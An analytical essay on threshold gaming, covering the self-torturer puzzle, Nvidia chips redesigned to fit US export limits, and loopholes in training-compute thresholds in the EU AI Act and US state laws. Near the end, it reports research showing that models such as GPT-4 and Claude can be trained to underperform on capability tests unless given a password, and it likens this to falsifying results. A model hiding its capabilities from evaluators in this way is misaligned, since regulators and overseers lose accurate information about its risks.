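Under premise one, we judge each step on its own. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that some choices can't be judged that way. They imagine a self-torturer who forgets every earlier step, thinks an injury is causing his pain and expects no further offers. He seems reasonable each time he takes the money. The original self-torturer faces the same choices, but he seems irrational if he ends up in agony, because he knew about the whole series.

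Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that many of our aims are "vague projects", which don't depend on what we do at any particular moment. An author needs many hours of work to finish a book, but no single hour is necessary. She will still finish if she reads one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon, but not if she reads every time she would rather read than write. To be rational, she has to work often enough overall. She may work on that Sunday, even though she would rather read and could still finish the book if she did, but she doesn't have to. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational although no single choice in it is, which Tenenbaum and Raffman call top-down irrationality. The self-torturer has two vague projects, making money and living without much pain, and he has to stop at a point that satisfies both.

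Keeping a garden or a border is a vague project too. On this view premise one is false, because the neighbour can rationally sue over a $200 strip as part of keeping her garden, even though the strip alone isn't worth a lawsuit. But she can also rationally wait in any given year. Tenenbaum and Raffman would call her irrational if she let the whole series pass, but they could not name the year she went wrong.

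They don't see this as a flaw. People who take a break from an important memo to surf the web usually go back to it in time, without deciding beforehand exactly when. This is less reassuring for a government, because ministers change and each new one may, like the amnesiac, see only the latest incident.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson doubts that the self-torturer calls for a new theory of rational choice. He argues that the puzzle may be just a case of the sorites paradox. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so by repeating that step we could conclude that no amount of sand is a heap. If the self-torturer's reasoning has the same structure, the fault may lie in the claim that no single step matters, which is close to premise two.

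### Whether some step must make a difference

Premise two can mean that no step does any harm, or only that no step does enough harm to justify a response. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues against the first claim. He imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. On average, her purchase adds one chicken's suffering. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) generalises the point. Whether many contributions each do a little harm or a few of them trigger a lot, the expected harm of a contribution is much the same.

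The torturers seem to escape this argument, because no turn of the switch appears to trigger anything. Parfit answered that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Kagan finds that hard to believe, since pain is bad because of how it feels, and argues instead that some turn must feel different. Suppose the experimenters ask the victim at every setting whether he is in pain. At setting 0 he says no. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would still say no at setting 1000. But he is in agony there and says yes, so his answer must change somewhere on the way. The change may be slight, and he might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next.

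Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan concerns vagueness. There is no obvious boundary between being in pain and not being in pain. Near the boundary, a victim asked whether he is in pain might say no at one setting and yes at the next, even though both feel the same, because either answer would be acceptable. A change in his answer would therefore not prove that his pain had changed. Kagan had considered a similar objection and held that spontaneous reports of how something feels are good evidence of how it feels. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that Kagan's conclusion is false. He adds that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in such cases. But if nobody can locate the threshold, a government can't use it to decide which slice to resist.

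Even if Kagan is right, his argument doesn't give the defender enough reason to respond to a single step. Suppose the neighbour's whole loss comes from one of the 30 strips, which supports her garden wall, and nobody knows which strip it is. Losing it would cost her $6,000, so each strip carries a 1 in 30 chance of a $6,000 loss, or an expected harm of $200, the same as before. Kagan compares the harm of a step with the benefit of taking it, so by his argument the man is wrong to take a strip that is worth less than $200 to him. But the neighbour is comparing that $200 with the $3,000 cost of a lawsuit. Kagan may have shown that small steps aren't harmless, but the second version of premise two still holds.

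Weighing steps one at a time also leads to odd conclusions when the steps are all alike. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker for whom every cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same small, independent chance of cancer. The calculation is the same for the first cigarette as for the ten-thousandth, so a smoker who relies on it must either never smoke or never stop, even though smoking a few and then quitting seems sensible.

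Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, entirely rejects the appeal to expected harm made by Kagan, Parfit and others. Kagan accepts that this appeal depends on what people know. A customer who is certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day can buy the 67th without causing any suffering, because the butcher reorders only at multiples of 25.

### Committing to an arbitrary line

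Even if no step stands out as the place to stop, people can choose one. The self-torturer could decide at the outset to stop at setting 25, and then do so. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss two versions of this idea. Michael Bratman argues that a self-torturer who abandons his plan at 25 has little reason to think he would keep to any later one. Duncan MacIntosh suggests picking a setting at random from a range that is clearly safe.

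Tenenbaum and Raffman aren't persuaded by either. A man who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has more money and feels no worse, and it is hard to see what he did wrong. A rational person could also abandon the plan and still stop well before the end.

This objection is convincing for a man alone with a dial, who controls the outcome completely, but a defender has a rival who is watching. Suppose the neighbour announces that she will sue if the fence passes an apple tree 25 centimetres inside her land. The tree is an arbitrary limit, because the sixth strip is worth no more than the fifth. But if the man moving the fence believes her, he stops there, and she loses $1,000 of land and pays no lawyer. If he goes past the tree and she does nothing, she loses more than another $200 strip, because he has learned that her threats are empty. Her announcement therefore makes ignoring the sixth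 strip more harmful than ignoring the others, so premise two may no longer hold for it.

The line also lets her decide before the year when waiting will again seem to do little harm. She can make it firmer by leaving the decision to someone else. The US Treasury similarly requires banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000 instead of letting them judge each one. Like any fixed rule, the line leaves little to argue about, since anyone can see whether the fence has passed the tree.

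The drawback of her announcement is that the man now knows he can take the first five strips without a lawsuit. Had he been unsure how she would react, he might have moved the fence once and stopped, in which case the announcement costs her $800. He also no longer has to go slowly, and can take all 25 centimetres in one night. Or he can leave the fence alone and stack his firewood on her side, since she threatened to sue only over the fence. She could set the limit closer to the boundary, but then she would have to sue whenever a storm tilted the fence a little, and he might doubt that she would.

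Kagan shows the value of this information by imagining a light above the butcher's counter that is green while a purchase will make no difference and yellow when the next one will trigger an order. Without the light, a customer has to treat every purchase as a risk, but with it she can buy freely whenever it is green. Similarly, a rival who knows where the line is can safely take every step short of it and risks a response only by crossing it.

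## Chips designed to fit export limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, publishes the figures at which a chip needs a licence, so companies that sell chips to China know the limits. Since 2022 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has designed a series of products that stay below those figures, and BIS has changed its rules in response.

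### The two limits of October 2022

BIS wanted to keep China from using advanced computing to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its own citizens. It couldn't observe those uses in advance, so it set limits on the chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of two thresholds.

The first threshold was a processing performance of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. The second threshold was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions between the chip and other chips but not between the chip and its memory.

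Links between chips matter because a large AI model can't be trained on one chip. Thousands of chips each do part of the arithmetic and keep exchanging results, so a fast chip with slow links may sit idle much of the time.

BIS said it would by default deny most licence applications, so a chip slightly over the threshold lost nearly the whole Chinese market. In tax terms, this made the threshold a notch.

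Both figures closely matched Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, which had a processing performance of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Its successor, the H100, reached about 15,800 and 900 GB/s. Nvidia had known roughly what the limits would be since late August 2022, when the government told it to stop selling both chips to China without a licence. It told investors in a filing that the requirement would also cover any future chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed.

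### The A800 and H800

Because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, Nvidia had to lower only one figure to avoid the requirement. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips whose links users could speed up, but Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. In 2023 it cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 GB/s and called the result the H800. The H800 also lacked most of the H100's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for physics simulations but AI developers rarely use. Both modified chips were as fast as the originals in the arithmetic used for AI training.

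An invented example shows why the slower links hurt performance less than the drop in bandwidth might suggest. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic, and exchanging the results takes 20 milliseconds at 900 GB/s or 45 milliseconds at 400 GB/s. If the chips calculate first and then exchange, the slower link lengthens a step from 120 milliseconds to 145, or about 21 percent. But if engineers can get the chips to exchange one set of results while calculating the next, a step takes 100 milliseconds at either speed. Buyers could therefore use better software to make up for part of the bandwidth they lost under the rule.

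### The redesign of October 2023

BIS reached a similar conclusion within a year. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips below the old limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips BIS had restricted, so BIS dropped the link-speed test. In a reply to a public comment in the same document, BIS said it had kept the test, but the new legal text doesn't contain it, and a summary BIS released with the rule confirms that it was removed.

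Without the link test, the A800 and H800 both needed a licence because their processing performance was above 4,800. A limit on performance alone would still have let customers buy several smaller chips that together did the work of a large one, so BIS added a second measure, performance density. This is a chip's processing performance divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with non-flat transistors.

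The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of such silicon, so its density is about 19.4. A hypothetical chip a quarter of that size would have a processing performance of about 3,950, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The new rule covers it. For chips meant for data centres, the thresholds became:

- **Licence required:** a processing performance of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
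- **Notification required:** a processing performance between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or of 1,600 or more with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

For chips in the second group, a seller had to notify BIS before exporting to China and wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to object. This made it hard to design a chip just under the main limit that avoided both requirements. A chip with a processing performance of 4,700 would need a density below 1.6, which would take more than 2,900 square millimetres of silicon, but chipmakers can print only about 858 square millimetres in one piece.

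BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, partly because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

### The H20 and Raimondo's warning

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell outside the lower group. Its processing performance was 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density was about 2.9, under the 3.2 threshold. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing circuitry switched off. That circuitry still counted towards the area used to calculate density, so disabling it lowered both figures.

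The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. But BIS no longer counted the speed of links between chips, so the H20 could match the H100's 900 GB/s. BIS had never counted memory speed, and the H20 could read 4,000 GB/s from memory, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

Memory speed matters most when people use a trained model. To write each word or part of a word, a chip generally has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. If these take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 could therefore answer a single user faster, although the H100 could serve many more people at once.

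BIS set a separate limit for consumer chips. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their processing performance was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored about 5,300. The company made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scored about 4,700.

| Rule | What it measured | Chip made to fit | What the chip kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance and link speed, both of which had to be high | A800 | All of the A100's processing performance |
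| October 2022 | The same | H800 | All of the H100's processing performance in AI training |
| October 2023, data-centre chips | Processing performance and density | H20 | The H100's link speed, with faster memory |
| October 2023, consumer chips | Processing performance | RTX 4090 D | About 89 percent of the RTX 4090's processing performance |

The H20 was already in preparation when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies at a defence conference in California in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Her warning amounted to a test of purpose, but the published rule had no such test, so companies could lawfully keep relying on its numerical limits.

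The government took 16 months to control the H20. In April 2025, under President Trump, it told Nvidia by letter that the chip needed an export licence. Nvidia reported in a filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, which the 2023 rule had left out. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter took effect, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

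After this change, Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the planned RTX 6000D had a memory speed of 1,398 GB/s, just below the limit of 1,400. By then the administration had agreed to allow H20 sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and its sales in the quarter to October 2025 came to only about $50 million.

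### Compliance or a defeated rule

On one reading, Nvidia simply followed the rules. BIS has said it wanted to restrict certain exports without unduly interfering with commercial trade, and companies can see from a published limit what they may still sell. Nvidia also really did limit its chips for China, whereas some French firms declared 49 employees but employed more. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

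On the other reading, the chips defeated the rule's purpose. The best evidence is BIS's own finding in 2023, because BIS wrote the first rule. A commenter in the public consultation had argued that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary. BIS answered that such programmes are "designed to follow the rules as they are written", so they couldn't make up for a rule that measured the wrong thing.

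The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024. The training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many benchmarks.

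The engineers worked around the slow links much as in the invented example, by having the chips exchange data while they calculated. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent of its capacity, to manage this communication, which left fewer units for calculation. Engineers using H100s might have reserved some units too.

DeepSeek's report on V3 shows that slow links did not stop a skilled team from training a strong model, but it doesn't show that the limits had no effect. The account is DeepSeek's own and covers one final training run. Much of the saving came from the model's design, which activates only a small part of its parameters for each word and so needs less arithmetic on any chip. A company with H100s could use the same design.

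The two readings also compare the chips with different alternatives. Both chips limited their buyers compared with having no rule, under which Chinese companies would have bought H100s. Both were failures compared with a rule that kept all chips good enough for advanced AI out of China. The test for gaming applied to the polluting plant uses the first comparison. The H800's link speed was 56 percent lower than the H100's, but its usefulness for training fell by much less. That makes it a fairly clear case of threshold gaming, although Nvidia broke no law.

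The H20 is harder to classify because it depends on which use of AI the rule was meant to limit. BIS wrote the 2023 changes to control chips for AI training, and the H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. For running finished models, it was about as good as the H100 and sometimes better. From late 2024, developers also began to train models on large amounts of text that the models themselves had generated. This made memory speed more important in training, so the H20 undermined the rule more than it had when Nvidia designed it.

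### The H200 and exports in late 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was not designed to fit a limit. It has a memory speed of 4,800 GB/s and the same processing performance as the H100, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. BIS kept that threshold, but in January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 GB/s. BIS had finally published a limit on memory speed, but it was high enough to admit the H200. The new limits also leave room for other existing products, including AMD's MI325X, which has a processing performance of about 20,900.

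Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions attached to the review. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the United States on their way to China were subject to a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued for the change, saying that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors.

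In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries reached the mainland in August, but that most of each buyer's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

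*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, summarises licensing data that a congressional committee published in November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved nearly 880,000. Tencent got permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted.

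Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why. According to Financial Express, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared the US limits. By late 2026, Beijing's own restrictions, meant to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors, were blocking more H200s than the American threshold was.

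### Renting the chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there could rent computing time to Chinese customers. It was unclear whether the 2023 rule prohibited this, though BIS now maintains that it always did.

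A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said it would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another listed country, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), or roughly 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). An aggregation rule covers data centres that share computing resources or workloads. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying customers headquartered in the US (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote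 Access*, 2026).

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a combined processing performance of about 32 million, so renting its equivalent abroad would now require a licence. But the new threshold limits only how much computing power a company can use at one time. At the same efficiency, 750 H800s could do the arithmetic for V3 in about five months without crossing the threshold. Limits on training compute apply to the total arithmetic instead.

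A company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. If it used them together to train one model, BIS would add them up because they would share a workload. If it used each site separately to answer its users' questions, the chips might not count as linked. BIS can still require a licence in such cases by informing an exporter that its chips are likely to end up in a restricted use, as it did with the H20.

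## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

The European Union and some US states use training-compute thresholds to decide which developers must do extra safety work. Unlike the US limit on rented chips, these thresholds apply however long the training takes.

### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9×10<sup>20</sup> operations. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 1,000 of these chips a year.

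Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so regulators estimate its risk from the compute used to train it. More training compute generally lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. A lower loss generally brings more abilities, and more abilities generally bring more risk, because people can misuse them and will rely on the model more widely. Heim and Koessler accept that all three relationships are loose, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

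Supporters favour compute thresholds mainly because they are practical. A developer can calculate the total compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, so safety duties can begin early. A cloud company can check the total from its own usage records without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold leaves small developers alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

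They also consider compute hard to game, since a developer that uses less of it with the same methods ends up with a weaker model. Similarly, a polluting plant with no uncounted pollutant to switch to could lower its reading only by polluting less. The argument assumes that the developer's methods stay the same. A developer that changes them may be able to lower the compute count and keep the model's abilities.

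### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

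According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the total includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training (the long main run on general data), fine-tuning (shorter training on selected data) and generating synthetic data (training material that models produce).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a report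 with each new model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for models above that threshold. Later amendments replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test like California's. Illinois legislators took a similar approach in SB 315.

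Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the revenue test by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries, but the test can still miss small developers. Bommasani and colleagues caution against thresholds based on developer size because small companies, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same compute threshold. Much of the research on gaps in compute thresholds examined these two texts and the EU AI Act.

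### A model trained in two stages

A company could train a model with 8×10<sup>24</sup> operations and later train it further with 4×10<sup>24</sup> more. Each stage is below the EU threshold, so the model exceeds it only if the two are counted together, for a total of 1.2×10<sup>25</sup>.

Recital 111 clearly adds the compute from both stages together if the company completes them before releasing the model. The words "prior to deployment" leave some doubt about a second stage that follows the release. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 mostly remove that doubt by treating further development by the same company as part of the same model.

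The American thresholds are ten times higher, so this model is far below them. The American texts have different rules for adding operations, which matter for a version ten times as large, with 8×10<sup>25</sup> operations followed by 4×10<sup>25</sup>.

| Rule | 8×10<sup>24</sup>, then 4×10<sup>24</sup> by the same company | 8×10<sup>25</sup>, then 4×10<sup>25</sup> by the same company |
|---|---|---|
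| EU AI Act | Crosses at the second stage | Over the line from the first stage |
| California, SB 53 | Below the line | Crosses at the second stage |
| New York, RAISE Act | Below the line | Probably the same as in California, whose law the amendments follow closely |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Below the line | Unclear, because the order did not mention fine-tuning |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Below the line | Not covered, because the bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over the line |

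A different company may carry out the second stage. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original training. For a model trained with 8×10<sup>24</sup>, that is about 2.7×10<sup>24</sup>, so a company adding 4×10<sup>24</sup> would become a provider. Recital 111 counts pre-training as well as fine-tuning, so the natural total for the modified model is 1.2×10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

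If the second company adds only 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> operations, the model has had 1.05×10<sup>25</sup> in total. But the second company has used less than a third of the original training compute, and the first company's own model is still at 8×10<sup>24</sup>, so on these rules neither has a model over the threshold. If the original training took C operations, the modified model exceeds the threshold when the addition is more than 10<sup>25</sup> − C, while the modifier becomes a provider when the addition is more than C/3. C/3 is the larger of the two whenever C is above 7.5×10<sup>24</sup>. When C is between 7.5×10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>, a second company can therefore take a model over the threshold, up to a total of about 1.33×10<sup>25</sup>, without anyone acquiring the duties.

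The excess is modest, and the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could look at other evidence. But modifications can accumulate. If three companies in turn each added 30 percent to the training compute of the model they received, the total would rise from 8×10<sup>24</sup> to 1.76×10<sup>25</sup>, though each addition would be under a third.

California's law has a wider gap of this kind if courts read it literally. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used enough compute to meet the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If one company uses 8×10<sup>25</sup> operations and an unrelated one adds 4×10<sup>25</sup>, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. The plant's owner created the same situation on paper by dividing the plant between two firms.

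Some minimum for counting added compute is still necessary. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that one model-sharing website listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training. If every addition counted, a hobbyist who slightly adjusted a model that was just below the threshold could become responsible for a systemic risk.

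For the American executive order, Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They base this figure on a published scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they look for a 2 percent fall to be confident that a model has improved. That fall requires 0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup>, or 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 percent. Replacing the Commission's one-third rule with a 15 percent rule would shrink the gap, which would begin at 8.7×10<sup>24</sup> and end at a total of 1.15×10<sup>25</sup>. But Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model with less than 1 percent of the original compute, so no percentage cleanly separates ordinary adjustment from disguised retraining.

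### Savings that the total misses

Adding up the compute from every training stage stops developers from getting under a threshold by splitting up a training run. It doesn't help when a developer needs less compute because it builds on something that already exists. Pistillo and Villalobos identify three such cases besides fine-tuning.

The first is reuse, in which a new model learns from an older one. In distillation, for example, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed up to about tenfold. They identify two legal problems. A student may fall below the threshold despite being about as capable as a model above it, and a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

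They conclude that the AI Act doesn't address reuse, which is slightly too strong. Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation, so the compute a teacher uses to write training material for the student seems to belong in the student's total. The recital doesn't mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher. The 2025 version of New York's bill explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

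California's law partly covers the unreleased teacher model, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above the compute threshold, even if it never sells the model. But the company can still release the student model without publishing the report required when it releases a frontier model.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student whose teacher was over the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10<sup>24</sup> in the EU. The first is easier to defend, because a flat tenfold cut would catch many students that saved much less compute than that. The saving of "up to" ten times is near the top of a wide range, and one of their own examples was only 40 percent smaller than its teacher. Some of the larger figures come from agents that learned tasks by trial and error, not from language models.

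The second case is expansion, in which developers add new, untrained parts to a trained model and continue training. Published experiments found that this took 20 to 76 percent less compute than training a model of the final size from scratch. With a 50 percent reduction, a model that would have needed 1.2×10<sup>25</sup> operations needs 6×10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The Act's cumulative total would probably cover an expansion whose two stages added up to more than 10<sup>25</sup>, but the operations that expansion avoids don't count toward that total.

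The third is using more computation when people use the model. A developer can have a model work longer on each question, or generate many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less training. In mathematics and coding, it can make up for an even larger reduction. The AI Act does not appear to count this computation, because it happens after deployment.

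Whether such a trade saves computation depends on how much the developer uses the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations normally uses about 10<sup>11</sup> for each unit of output, and that this number rises with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> would then need about 10<sup>12</sup>. Suppose a developer trains the smaller model and runs it at 10<sup>14</sup>, a thousand times its normal level, to match the larger one. The developer saves 9.9×10<sup>25</sup> operations in training but uses 9.9×10<sup>13</sup> more for each unit of output, so it breaks even after a trillion units. A popular chatbot would pass that point quickly, but someone who wanted a few very good answers, perhaps to plan an attack, would never reach it. Pistillo and Villalobos may be right that the extra computation will discourage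 most companies, but it protects least against the rare use that regulators worry about most.

Whether any of these savings is gaming depends on the developer's motive. Heim and Koessler describe gradual efficiency gains as natural progress, not circumvention, and most developers would reuse a model to save money even without a threshold. The effect on the rule is the same either way, as with the plant's worn seals.

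### Avoiding the systemic-risk category

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) ask how companies might engage in avoision under the AI Act. Avoision is disputed conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include only conduct that obeys the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and is profitable. On profitability, they cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Neither figure is specific to the duties for systemic risk.

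They expect developers to stay out of the systemic-risk category partly by keeping their count of training operations low, either by relying on small models that perform as well as larger ones or by distilling small models from large ones. They also say that spreading training over many separate devices can make the total very hard to measure, which might give a developer a plausible excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold. They recommend technical standards for counting operations in such cases.

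The other way is to lower test results, because the Act also lets officials classify a model by its measured capabilities. A developer could choose tests on which its model looks unimpressive, or train the model to do badly unless someone enters a password. Researchers have shown that the password method works with GPT-4 and Claude. Yew and colleagues compare it to the software Volkswagen used to lower its cars' emissions during official tests. Volkswagen broke the law, which suggests that the password method doesn't belong in their taxonomy. Choosing convenient tests may be avoision, but secretly weakening a model during testing is much closer to falsifying the results.

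### Whether anyone is gaming the thresholds

Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little avoision under the Act had been documented, since the law was new and companies were still working out their response. They support most of their predictions with cases from other areas of law. Their taxonomy lists strategies that could benefit developers and does not document what developers have done.

A fall in training compute is by itself weak evidence of threshold gaming. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, released in February. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could improve a model a great deal with more training after the main run, and could do so sooner by starting from a smaller model. The legal timing also makes gaming less likely, because both models were well above the EU threshold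 by outside estimates, the American executive order was no longer in force, and California's governor had not yet signed SB 53.

Economists would look for bunching, an unusual number of models just below 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>, but there are too few models for this to work well. A count expected to be about N typically varies by √N through chance alone, so an excess must be larger than about 2√N to stand out. A 29 percent excess, like that of Italian firms below the €65,000 line, would stand out only if researchers expected at least 48 models in the range just below the threshold. A 13 percent excess, like that of US companies near the $75 million line, would need about 240. By outside counts, there were about 30 public models anywhere above 10<sup>25</sup> in April 2025.

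The data are also poor. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it, with some error. Similar errors almost erased the bulge in Garicano and colleagues' simulated French firms. The normal shape of the distribution is uncertain too, and the whole distribution moves upward every year.

Regulators have better access but depend on developers to come forward. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or to confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant training run. Cloud companies already keep billing records that would help, but these don't cover a developer's own data centres or work spread across several providers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that many companies never complied with an earlier New York AI rule that let them decide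 for themselves whether it covered them. French employers' declared workforce figures had a similar weakness.

### Heim and Hooker on compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, disputes two steps in the reasoning that links compute to risk.

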